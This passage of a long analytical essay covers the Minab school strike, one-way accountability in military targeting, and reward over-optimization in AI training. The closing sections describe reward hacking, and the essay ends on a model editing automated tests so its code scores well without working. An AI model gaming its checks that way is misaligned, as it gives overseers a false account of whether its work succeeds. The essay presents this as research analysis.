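| Airwars, updated October 2026 | 157–168 | 157 people identified by name, of whom 123 were children |
| Iranian state media, early March | 168 | Total deaths |
| Iranian officials, quoted by The New York Times in March | At least 175 | Mostly children |
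| Iranian state media, quoted by Cohen in July | 182 | 168 children and 14 adults |

The lower counts are more credible. The prosecutor reduced the earlier official total of 168 after investigators used DNA tests to identify many of the victims, and Iran's government had no obvious interest in a smaller number. Airwars reached almost the same figure by checking names against other sources. The count of 182 probably includes some people twice, because 168 was originally the total for adults and children together.

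### What officials have said publicly

Officials have said little on the record about the cause. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, told a congressional committee in May that the incident "correlated with a US strike", but described the site as an active Revolutionary Guard base and did not accept responsibility. Hegseth said in April that it was still under investigation. President Donald Trump first blamed Iran and later conceded in a television interview that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been the cause. In October the Airwars record still listed the official American position as "under investigation".

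Most of this account of the failures therefore depends on anonymous sources, and some parts are much better supported than others. Anyone with satellite images can verify that the building had changed. Several news organizations, including The Washington Post (2026), independently heard that outdated target data was the likely cause. The Post spoke to a US official and a person familiar with the targeting. At least three organizations reported the 2019 note, although they may have shared sources. The report of bypassed alerts comes from CNN's three sources. The claim that staff expected Maven to catch old data has the weakest support, because it comes from a second-hand report of what unnamed officials said.

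### Database failure, reliance on AI or a rush for targets

Officials who spoke to The New York Times in March thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, and blamed ordinary human error. In a close precedent from the Kosovo war, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and killed three people. The CIA, working partly from outdated maps, had mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. The CIA's director told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his staff were "spread thin". The bombing happened 18 years before Project Maven began, so bad records and misplaced trust between agencies can cause such a strike without AI.

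The same staffing problem seems to have returned. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career while the military focused on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work. He also said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would probably not have made this error, because a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Software could run such a search, and targeting experts have since proposed automatic checks against public services like Google Maps. But Maven was already in use, and no account mentions it raising an alarm about the school.

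The case for blaming AI combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that AI selected the school, and there is no good evidence for it. Critics quoted by Klare attributed targeting errors in the wider campaign to overreliance on AI, and The Decoder reports that Claude, used within Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. However, the base was probably on American target lists long before then, and the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets.

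The other claim is that staff trusted AI to catch a human mistake. CCTV reports that Pentagon investigators named overreliance on AI as one cause, alongside faulty intelligence and old images. This need not contradict what officials said in March. An official asked whether AI had picked the school could truthfully have said no, even if staff had relied on AI to check the list.

People often defer to a machine even when their job is to correct it, a tendency called automation bias. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The ship's combat system had labelled the airliner with a fighter jet icon, and the crew fired despite data that contradicted the label. At Minab, staff would have trusted the absence of an alarm, which is harder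 to question than a wrong label because there is nothing on the screen to examine. In the volunteer's dilemma, software that people wrongly believe is checking is worse than no extra reviewer, because it catches nothing and gives everyone else a reason to check less.

Crootof blames the Pentagon's decision-making process, not the technology. She points out that the previous administration had hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm and that Hegseth's Pentagon eliminated their positions. The cuts could have made reliance on software more dangerous, because they left fewer people whose main job was to look for civilians.

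The demand for many targets on the first day is the only one of the three explanations that resembles optimization. American forces hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days of the war, according to the Wall Street Journal, as cited by The Decoder. If re-checking one entry takes two hours, 3,000 entries would occupy 100 analysts for five 12-hour days. The two-hour figure is only an assumption, but it illustrates the choice commanders faced between a long list, a thorough check and an immediate start. If their superiors judged them by the number of targets ready on the first day, checking would have suffered as Neth's model predicts.

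The sources contain no evidence that anyone was judged by the length of the target list, such as a quota or a promotion that depended on it. Commanders may have wanted many targets because they hoped to destroy Iran's forces before those forces could disperse, which would be a real military goal. That explanation is weaker for a building, which cannot move, although the people and boats at a naval base can.

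Even strong pressure for targets would explain only the last stage of the failure. The database entry was wrong by 2016, and the correction stalled in 2019, when nobody was preparing the first-day list. Human and database failures therefore best explain how the school came to be listed, while pressure for speed or numbers may explain why the warnings did not prevent the strike. Bypassing those warnings also lowered the strike threshold in practice.

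Records of the alerts could help show whether officers bypassed warnings about old data out of habit or because they were rushed. If they bypassed them just as often in quieter weeks, they had probably come to regard the warnings as normal. If the rate jumped on 28 February and fell once headquarters needed fewer targets, the rush is the better explanation. Investigators would also want to know how many other outdated entries commanders approved that day, because they could not tell from a single disaster whether the checks failed once or hardly operated at all.

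The choice of remedy depends on the answer. Connecting the databases would have shown the 2019 note to the people developing targets, which might have been enough. But if CNN's sources are right, commanders had already bypassed warnings about old data and might have bypassed this one too. A stricter rule would block strikes on any entry past a certain age until a named officer had compared it with current images and signed for the result. That rule would have shortened the opening target list or delayed the start of the war.

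## Accountability that runs in one direction

A commander who delays a strike to check an old record may lose a real target, but striking at once may kill civilians. His choice depends partly on the consequences he would face for each error. If his superiors will blame him for the lost target and nobody will blame him for the civilians, he has a reason to strike on weak evidence. This one-way accountability can increase the number of mistaken targets even without a quota, a faulty score or a new order.

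### How the cost of errors sets the threshold

Suppose an officer believes that a target is military with probability *p*. Let *C* be the cost to him of a mistaken strike and *M* the cost to him of leaving a real target alone. If he strikes, his expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. If he holds back, it is *pM*. Striking is cheaper for him when (1 − *p*)*C* < *pM*, which rearranges to

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *M*)

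The threshold depends only on the ratio of *C* to *M*. With *M* fixed at 1, it is 91% if *C* is 10, 50% if *C* is 1 and 9% if *C* is 0.1.

For example, an army might have evidence on 1,000 sites and correctly give 400 of them a 95% chance of being military, 300 a 70% chance and 300 a 20% chance.

| Cost of a mistaken strike (*C*) | Threshold | Sites struck | Military sites hit | Civilian sites hit |
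|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 400 | 380 | 20 |
| 1 | 50% | 700 | 590 | 110 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 1,000 | 650 | 350 |

The evidence and the proxy's accuracy are the same in every row, but the number of mistaken targets rises from 20 to 350.

*C* is the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. A penalty of 10 that follows only one mistaken strike in a hundred gives a *C* of 0.1. An army that seldom acknowledges its errors can therefore have severe rules and still operate with a threshold of 9%.

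*M* and *C* also determine how much an officer gains from checking. Without a check, the best he can do is choose the smaller of two risks, *pM* and (1 − *p*)*C*, so a perfect check is worth at most that amount. For a database entry that is 95% likely to be right, the check is worth 0.5 if *C* is 10, but only 0.005 if *C* is 0.1.

At Minab, this effect on checking probably mattered more than the threshold. Commanders presumably thought the building was very likely military because it was listed as part of a naval base, so it would have passed even a 91% threshold. But they would have had much more reason to check again if they had faced serious consequences for a mistake.

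### What the law requires in case of doubt

Article 50 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt. Article 57 requires them to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The United States has not joined the treaty. In *Drone Warfare, Civilian Deaths, and the Narrative of Honest Mistakes*, the philosophers Talbert and Wolfendale cite the criticism that the United States accepts only a duty to take feasible precautions "in good faith". In 2023 the Pentagon moved closer to the treaty by revising its law of war manual to require commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

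Neither text gives a percentage. Read literally, Article 50 would forbid almost every strike, because some doubt nearly always remains. When Britain ratified the treaty, it declared that the presumption of civilian status applies only where there is substantial doubt. Still, the presumption implies that the probability of a person being a fighter must be above 50% before an attack, so a mistaken strike has to count for more than a missed target. An officer with a threshold of 9% would attack people who were ten times as likely to be civilians as fighters.

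The duty to verify is especially important for mistakes, because the law's limit on excessive civilian deaths hardly applies to them. That limit compares expected civilian deaths with the expected military advantage, and planners who think a school is a naval building don't expect to kill any pupils. Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) makes this point about Minab and concludes that the attack almost certainly violated the duty of precaution, which the United States accepts as customary law. An analysis in Lawfare notes that the US military has often taken such precautions before attacking, by studying daily life around a site and drawing up no-strike lists.

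Whether a mistake can be a crime depends on what the attacker knew. A reckless person knows of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and disregards it, while a negligent person should have known of the risk but did not. *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) examines the case law. Several international courts have accepted recklessness as enough for a war crime, though not consistently, and the International Committee of the Red Cross accepts recklessness but not negligence. The International Criminal Court's founding treaty sets a stricter standard that excludes recklessness. A state may owe reparations even when no individual is guilty.

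This distinction can discourage officers from checking. An officer who reads a warning about old intelligence and strikes anyway may be reckless, while one who never opens the warning is at most negligent, unless a court finds that he avoided it on purpose. If his superiors do not penalize him for failing to look, he is legally safer leaving the warning unread.

### What followed earlier mistakes

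In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and killed 42 staff and patients. The military concluded that nobody had committed a war crime, but it gave 16 service members administrative penalties, such as reprimands and removal from command.

On 29 August 2021 a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including an aid worker and seven children from his family. Three days earlier a suicide bomber at the city's airport had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans, so everyone involved knew how deadly missing another bomber could be. Observers took ordinary acts, such as loading a package gently into a car, as signs of a plot. General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, at first called the strike "righteous". The Pentagon admitted the error a week after The New York Times published evidence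 that the driver was an aid worker. Its investigator called the strike an honest mistake, and the Pentagon punished nobody.

The discipline after Kunduz shows that *C* was not zero. But both strikes drew worldwide attention, which most strikes do not, and foreign journalists could easily reach the victims' employers or colleagues.

For those, the best evidence is a set of more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of alleged civilian casualties from air strikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. Khan obtained them by suing the Defense Department, and The New York Times published most of them starting in December 2021 as *The Civilian Casualty Files*. Assessors called an allegation credible if they thought a strike had more likely than not harmed civilians. They accepted just over 200 and rejected about 1,100. Some of the rejected allegations were presumably wrong, for instance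 because another country's aircraft had carried out the strike.

Khan reported in the newspaper that none of the records contained a finding of wrongdoing or disciplinary action. Hathaway and Khan add that, to their knowledge, no American service member has ever faced criminal responsibility for such mistakes in the counterterrorism campaigns. Some admitted errors led to little further inquiry. In November 2016, a task force looking for an explosives factory north of Raqqa mistook white bags in a walled compound for ammonium nitrate. It struck a truck leaving the site, mistook the effects for a secondary explosion, and then received approval to strike three buildings. Assessors later found no ammonium nitrate and judged that the compound was more likely a cotton gin. They acknowledged two civilian deaths but recommended against a full investigation, saying that it would not reveal any "new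 information or lessons learned".

These records are strong evidence that *C* was low, but they contain little about *M*. An officer who lets a suspect go may also rarely face a formal inquiry, unless the suspect then carries out an attack. The ratio could still be lopsided, because a missed fighter may kill the officer's comrades, while a mistaken strike kills strangers.

The files also cannot show what threshold officers used, because they leave out the cases in which officers held back. At the supposed explosives factory, the task force may have been willing to strike on weak evidence, or it may have overrated the evidence because it expected to find explosives. Hathaway and Khan favour the second explanation, confirmation bias. An army could tell the two explanations apart by having analysts record their confidence before each strike. If strikes often go ahead at 60% confidence, the threshold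 is too low. If analysts report 95% confidence but are right 60% of the time, they are overconfident, and higher penalties alone may not correct that.

### Accountability for the forecast but not the deaths

The American military held its planners to one number, the civilian deaths they estimated before a strike. If the estimate was too high, the strike could not go ahead. In June 2015, Dutch aircraft carried out a night strike, planned by the United States, on a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The planners estimated that no civilians would die. They did not know that displaced families were living around the industrial district. The explosives in the factory blew up, and a military investigation found that the blast destroyed 111 buildings and killed as many as 70 civilians.

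The US Air Force's chief of targets told investigators that his staff had spent hours reworking the target to make the estimate "executable", and that this was standard practice in the campaign. They could lower the estimate by choosing weapons with a smaller blast. A smaller blast reduces the harm from the weapon itself, but the military's estimates often failed to predict secondary explosions. Hathaway and Khan report that these explosions caused nearly a third of the civilian casualties the military acknowledged.

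Goodhart's law fits Hawija better than it fits Minab. The Hawija planners searched for a strike plan that scored well on a proxy, and the proxy left out the danger that killed most of the victims. One-way accountability helped create this optimization pressure, because a high casualty estimate stopped a strike, but people seldom faced consequences if the death toll turned out to be high. If superiors had regularly compared estimates with the deaths that followed, planners would have had less to gain from an estimate that was too low.

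### Who counts as a civilian

An army can also lower *C* by not recording its mistakes as mistakes. In May 2012 Jo Becker and Scott Shane, citing several administration officials, reported in The New York Times that the Obama administration in effect counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless explicit intelligence proved after their deaths that they were innocent. Some officials defended the method, arguing that people near a known al-Qaeda member were probably involved with the group. In 2016 the office of the Director of National Intelligence denied that the government treated all such men as combatants. The denial does not settle what officials did earlier. Even a weaker version of the rule could have a similar effect if investigators looked for evidence of innocence only occasionally.

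Doubtful classification also extended to women and children. In March 2019, American aircraft bombed a crowd near Baghuz, Syria, while supporting local allies against the Islamic State. An analyst wrote on a secure chat system, "We just dropped on 50 women and children." More than two years later, Central Command said that the strikes had killed 16 fighters and four civilians. It did not classify another 60 dead as civilians, partly because women and children in the Islamic State sometimes took up arms. The ground unit that requested the strike also did the first casualty assessment.

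Even without such rules, assessors can miss errors because they rely on the same material as the people who chose the target. In March 2017 the coalition struck four sites in Tabqa, Syria. The intelligence on one, a supposed weapons factory, was 10 and 28 months old and described its earlier use as a bakery. Another was a supposed police station that had been a fire station. People posted photographs and videos of casualties from a bakery and a fire station, but the assessors rejected both claims for insufficient evidence. They had no footage of the strike on the police station, and heat and smoke obscured part of the two minutes recorded after the strike on the factory. They accepted that ten civilians had died at the other two sites.

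Visiting a site can reveal more, but the records describe only one visit by American officials to collect evidence, after a March 2017 strike in Mosul that killed at least 101 civilians. The New York Times sent reporters to the sites of about a hundred incidents and found that misidentification was a major factor in 17% of them, compared with 4% of the cases that the military had accepted as credible. Part of this gap may come from which sites the reporters chose or could reach, but it is large enough to suggest that the official files understate misidentification.

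### How uncounted errors keep a bad proxy in use

If an army kills 1,000 people on the basis of a signature and 200 of them are civilians, the signature's true accuracy is 80%. If 180 of those civilians are men of military age and the army counts all such men as combatants, it records 20 mistakes and an accuracy of 98%. With *C* set at 10, the army should stop using the signature, because 80% is below the 91% threshold, but it would continue because the accuracy it recorded is above it. Such an army would kill many civilians by mistake even if its commanders cared a great deal about avoiding it.

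The counting rule is also circular. If being a man in a certain place helps make someone a target and later gets him recorded as a combatant, a strike on the wrong man seems to confirm the signature. Analysts then grow more confident with more strikes without learning anything about accuracy.

Missing casualty counts do more lasting damage than a low threshold, because without them analysts can't tell when a signature has stopped working or a class of records has gone out of date. The resulting proxy drift can occur without optimization pressure. Some pressure may still exist, because officials like to cite low civilian casualties as evidence of careful targeting. Where the unit that ordered a strike also counts the dead, as at Baghuz, Campbell's law predicts that the count will be distorted.

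Recording errors is not enough either, unless someone collects the findings and changes how the army selects its next targets. The Tabqa assessors noticed the old intelligence in 2017, almost nine years before old intelligence contributed to the strike on the Minab school.

### The 2022 civilian-harm plan and the cuts

After the Kabul strike and the publication of the casualty files, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan in August 2022. The plan called for a common system for recording reports of civilian harm, specialists at the main military commands, and a centre to study past incidents and share the lessons. It also directed the military to look for ways to reduce misidentification, such as challenging analysts' assumptions before a strike.

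In terms of the threshold formula, the plan raised the chance that a mistake would come to light, rather than relying mainly on punishment. It also made checking easier for commanders by providing staff whose main job was to check. The estimate of *p* could improve too, because analysts would learn which signs had misled their predecessors.

The Pentagon intended to phase the plan in through 2025, but Hegseth began cutting the civilian-harm staff that year, before the phase-in was complete. In an impeachment resolution filed in September 2026, Representative Thomas Massie also says that Hegseth moved to repeal the military's civilian-protection requirements before the school strike, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

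Supporters of the cuts could argue that commanders and military lawyers already had a duty to protect civilians and that another layer of staff slows decisions. Extra reviewers can also weaken checking if everyone relies on everyone else. But the specialists had a distinct task, and removing them did not assign it to a named commander. We don't know how many deaths the plan prevented, because it never operated in full and the military fought different campaigns before and after it.

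### How the Pentagon handled the Minab investigation

The US military normally assesses the damage from a strike in three stages. Within a week of the Minab strike, it had completed the first two, which covered basic questions such as whether the missiles had hit their intended target. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, examine all the relevant images and intelligence. Cohen reports that by early July nobody had ordered this review, although his sources said the military almost always orders one straight after a notable strike.

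A separate investigation had begun in March under an officer from outside Central Command, who submitted draft findings in April. Central Command then kept the report. According to the sources, it also gave only a handful of officers access to the interviews with the service members involved, although commanders still launching strikes on Iran could have learned from them.

A US official gave Cohen a different explanation. He said the independent investigation was meant to replace the third-stage review, because the incident clearly needed a thorough inquiry by people with no role in the strike. He attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and involved many layers. This is plausible, since the database entry was about a decade out of date. His account does not explain why so few officers could see the interviews, and one of the sources said both reviews could have gone ahead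 at the same time.

The DIA also had a recent reason for caution. In 2025 it carried out a third-stage review of American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites without waiting for a request. CNN reported on the review, which contradicted President Trump's claim that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. Hegseth and the White House were furious, and Hegseth later fired the agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, though this does not prove that the review was the reason. But one source told Cohen that Pentagon and Central Command leaders did not want a repeat of that episode after Minab.

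If so, analysts faced a second form of one-way accountability, in which reporting that a strike had gone wrong was more dangerous for them than staying silent. The threshold formula applies to them too. An analyst who expects to lose his position for an unwelcome finding, and to face no penalty for staying silent, will report only errors he is nearly certain of. Commanders then receive fewer corrections, and the records used for the next strike stay wrong for longer.

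Outside pressure had little visible effect. In July, more than two dozen Democratic senators wrote to demand an unclassified account within a week and a plan to prevent a recurrence (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon replied that the investigation was ongoing. In mid-October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest. According to Crust News' summary of that story, the report had been almost finished for months.

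In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports the mission's finding that the missiles were aimed at the school building and had not gone astray. This does not mean that the attackers knew it was a school. The mission argued that they had been reckless in failing to verify the target, a failure it called "beyond mere negligence" (quoted in Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*).

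The White House and State Department rejected the findings and attacked the UN Human Rights Council, which had set up the mission. The legal scholar Gabor Rona, a more sympathetic reader, argues in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (2026) that the mission could have made a more convincing case. Recklessness requires awareness of the risk, and the best evidence on that would be the alerts that commanders reportedly bypassed and the interviews that Central Command restricted. By withholding this evidence, the Pentagon makes it harder both to establish a crime and to clear anyone who acted reasonably.

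### Whether harsher punishment would help

Officers have to act on incomplete information, and the law generally judges them by what they could reasonably have known at the time. This principle is often called the Rendulic rule, after a German general accused of needless destruction in Norway. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of that charge in 1948 because he had honestly but wrongly believed that a Soviet advance made the destruction necessary.

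Punishing every error would also deter lawful strikes. In the example of 1,000 sites, raising *C* from 10 to 100 lifts the threshold to 99%, and the army strikes nothing. This spares the last 20 civilian sites but also 380 military ones, which the enemy may use to kill soldiers or other civilians. The objection is weaker in Colombia, where the soldiers knew that their victims were civilians, so a court could deter them without deterring any lawful act.

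Severe penalties can also lead people to hide mistakes. If doubling the penalty makes officers hide enough errors to halve the chance of punishment, *C* does not change. The army then gains no deterrence and loses half its information about errors. Hathaway, in a part of the article that Khan did not work on, argues that broader criminal liability for individuals will not reduce errors caused by faulty systems. She would put more weight on the duty of states to correct those systems.

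Talbert and Wolfendale reply that calling a harm an "honest mistake" excuses too much. A person who harms someone unknowingly can still deserve blame if he failed to notice the danger because he cared too little about the victim. They also object to examining only what each individual knew. Many people with partial knowledge contribute to a strike, so it may be that none of them knew civilians would die, and then no one seems responsible. They cite the political scientist Neta Crawford's finding that civilian deaths rose and fell as the US military changed its rules, which suggests that many of the deaths were avoidable.

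The two positions can be combined, because an army can treat an error differently from a failure to check or report it. American civil aviation does something similar. Since 1976, a confidential reporting system has given pilots limited protection from penalties when they promptly report unintentional violations, though not for accidents or crimes. A military version could protect an analyst who reports that he misread an image, and discipline a commander who overrode a warning without recording a reason. It would need investigators outside the chain of command, since a commander has little reason to expose his own decision. It would also need a rule that the DIA automatically begins its third-stage review after any strike with credible reports of civilian deaths.

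## How learned rewards go wrong in AI training

Training on a reward model applies optimization pressure by design. Researchers can repeat the training in a laboratory and compare the proxy with the true goal at every stage, so they know fairly well how much pressure they can apply before a learned reward stops tracking that goal. They know less about a newer problem, in which models earn a good score by tampering with the test.

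### From human comparisons to a trained model

The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with a language model that can already follow simple instructions. For each of many thousands of prompts, the model writes two answers and a person marks the better one. The reward model is usually another language model, modified to output a single number for each answer.

Developers fit the reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula, which treats each human choice as a noisy sign of a difference in quality. If answers A and B have scores *r*A and *r*B, the probability that a person prefers A is

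1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*A − *r*B)))

If two outputs have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%. A one-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scoring output to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Fitting adjusts the reward model's weights to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

Developers can then use the scores in two ways. In best-of-*n* selection, the language model writes *n* answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts the language model over many rounds to make high-scoring answers more likely.

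Most developers also penalize the model for straying from its original behaviour. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer the new model gives, one takes the logarithm of how many times likelier the answer has become, and then averages over all its answers. Training maximizes

average reward − β × KL divergence

where β is the price of straying. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(*r*/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. With β at 1, a three-point lead makes an answer about 20 times as likely, relative to the others, as it was before training.

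### Where the errors come from

People giving feedback on a model's outputs sometimes choose one that only looks right. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) mentions a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. According to *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026), Wen and colleagues found in 2025 that training on human feedback made a model's wrong answers more convincing without making its answers more correct.

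This kind of bias is worse than carelessness. Random mistakes partly cancel out as the data grow, but if people consistently favour confident answers, more data will train the reward model to score those answers higher.

Comparisons also cover only a small part of what a model could write. In an example from Gao and his co-authors, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model learns to reward length. Beyond the lengths in that data, extra words stop improving the answers, but the score keeps rising.

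Such gaps matter because training moves the model toward high-scoring answers, including those scored highly by mistake, and these can be far from the answers that people compared. For example, a model might give 1,000 kinds of answer equally often, of which the reward model scores 999 correctly and gives one bad kind the top score. A random pair includes the bad kind only 0.2% of the time, so the reward model ranks at least 99.8% of pairs correctly. But a model that fully maximizes this reward will give only the bad kind of answer.

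The KL penalty prevents this only if the error is small enough. Suppose the original model would write a bad answer once in a million times, every other answer scores zero, and β is 1. If the reward model overrates the bad answer by 5 points, the optimal model gives that answer only about 0.015% of the time. If the reward model overrates it by 20 points, the optimal model gives it 99.8% of the time. Testing the reward model on ordinary answers would probably miss both errors.

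Developers nevertheless judge reward models mostly by accuracy, the share of pairs they rank correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several experiments in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily produce better language models. Accuracy also does not measure the size of the score differences. A reward model could rank every pair correctly but score the good answers only a hundredth of a point above the bad ones. With β at 1, training would then make the good answers only about 1% more likely relative to the bad ones.

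### The over-optimization curves

The classic measurement comes from Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, who used models of the GPT-3 generation. Human labels were too expensive to collect in the quantities needed, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers and defined its score, the "gold" score, as the true goal. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels. They then optimized a language model against each small reward model and recorded how the gold score changed.

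The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, two simple formulas fit the gold score:

- best-of-*n*: *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the coefficient in the KL penalty. Roughly, α is the initial benefit of optimization, and β is how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it.

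The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-*n*, the peak is at *d* = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, it is at *d* = exp(α/β − 1). If optimization continues past the peak, the gold score falls back to its starting value when the KL divergence reaches 4 times its value at the peak for best-of-*n*, and about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-*n* peaks at a KL divergence of 6.25. Since *n* answers give a divergence of log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, this peak is at about 1,400 answers per prompt. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion answers, so in practice best-of-*n* in this example would waste effort long before it made the model worse than the original.

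The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimization, perhaps because it started out better. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so in these experiments a more capable model was no better at exploiting the reward model's errors.

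Normally distributed noise can't explain why the true score falls, since it would only slow the score's rise. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization produces answers unlike those in the training data. They did not expect to see adversarial Goodhart, because their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

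The experiment also leaves out the first source of error, biased human labels. The gold model always labelled pairs according to its own score, so the curves measure only the gap between the labels and the reward model fitted to them. Training on real human choices adds another gap, between those choices and what people want.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the result to methods that skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on comparisons. It found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not remove the over-optimization and may have made it worse. Leaving out the reward model therefore doesn't avoid the problem, because the errors come from the limits of what a model can learn from the comparisons.

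### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their theory, if a developer has *M* comparisons and allows a KL divergence of *K*, the largest possible gain in true reward is roughly proportional to the square root of the smaller of log *M* and *K*. Allowing more divergence than about log *M* brings no benefit and risks over-optimization.

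They tested the part about data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (*M*). For their smallest reward model, the square root of log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, while a straight line in *M* explained only 57%. The plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is less certain than the general pattern of sharply diminishing returns. Increasing *M* from 600 to 300,000, a factor of 500, raises the square root of log *M* by only 40%.

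Aouad and colleagues repeated the test with noisy labels, a third of which disagreed with the gold model's ranking. The pattern was similar, which supports the view that random labelling mistakes are manageable. They did not test labels with a consistent bias.

Collecting new comparisons during training and refitting the reward model on them may help more than starting with a larger set, because the new data cover the kinds of answers the model being trained has begun to give. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the training into *k* such rounds would raise the final gold score by β*d* log *k*. They did not test this, and the calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round.

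### What the KL penalty can and cannot do

A penalty can be added to training to keep a model from straying so far from its starting point that it gets worse. In the OpenAI experiments, this penalty worked like stopping training early. The gold score leveled off sooner, but at any given KL divergence it was no better than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues note that this result may depend on their training settings.

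*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the reward's errors are thick-tailed, meaning that huge errors are not too rare, a model can earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original model. Its true performance need not improve at all.

The proof works by moving a little probability to the rare answers with enormous scores. If the chance of a reward above *t* is 1/*t*³, only one answer in a billion scores above 1,000. If training increases their share to 1%, the average reward rises by about 15 points at a KL divergence of only 0.15. Raising the share of answers that score above a million to just 0.001% produces the same rise at a divergence of 0.0003. If the reward were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a 15-point rise would require a divergence of at least 112.5.

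In the thick-tailed case, at least 99% of the model's answers are the same as before, so it is hardly more useful, even though its average reward looks excellent. The KL penalty fails because the logarithm in the divergence grows much more slowly than the reward.

A fixed limit on the KL divergence may even reduce quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a model that can change the quality of its answers, how often it exploits an error and how extreme each exploit is. When the average reward is already large, making the rare exploits more extreme can raise it more than writing better answers. Training then favors using the limited divergence for exploits and letting quality fall.

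If errors instead have thin tails and are independent of true quality, then in theory true quality can rise without limit as the penalty is weakened. Kwa and colleagues therefore checked two open reward models for thick tails. The scores looked roughly normal for 16,000 answers from an ordinary chat model, though one test on random strings of text was ambiguous. They also searched for inputs with extreme scores. Using the best one they found in 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of more than 13. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible inputs, but it found no sign of tails thick enough for the catastrophic case.

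Thin-tailed, independent errors should not produce the downturn that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the errors were not independent of quality, and Majka and El-Mhamdi also found that such dependence can change the outcome. In one simple example, the reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly right but makes large random errors on mediocre ones. The highest scores then go to overrated mediocre answers, so stricter selection eventually stops finding excellent ones. Since real errors probably depend on quality, Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

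Developers could cap the reward so that no single answer earns an enormous score. That removes the thick tail of extreme scores but can create a new mismatch between the reward and what the developers want. If a stock-trading program's rewards were capped for losses as well as gains, for instance, a ruinous loss would score the same as a large one, and training would not teach the program to avoid the ruinous one.

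### A wrong reward and a cheated reward

All the failures so far involve rewarding the wrong thing. The reward model gives too high a score to an answer that the language model actually wrote. In an older case from 2016, a program learned to score highly in a boat-racing game without finishing the course, because the score didn't depend on finishing. The program broke nothing and had no information about what its designers wanted.

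A system can also cheat to get a reward that is sound. If the task is to make some code run correctly, a good set of automatic tests is a reasonable reward, since correct code passes and faulty code fails. If a model edits the tests, its score no longer depends on whether the code works, even though the original tests rewarded the right kind of code.

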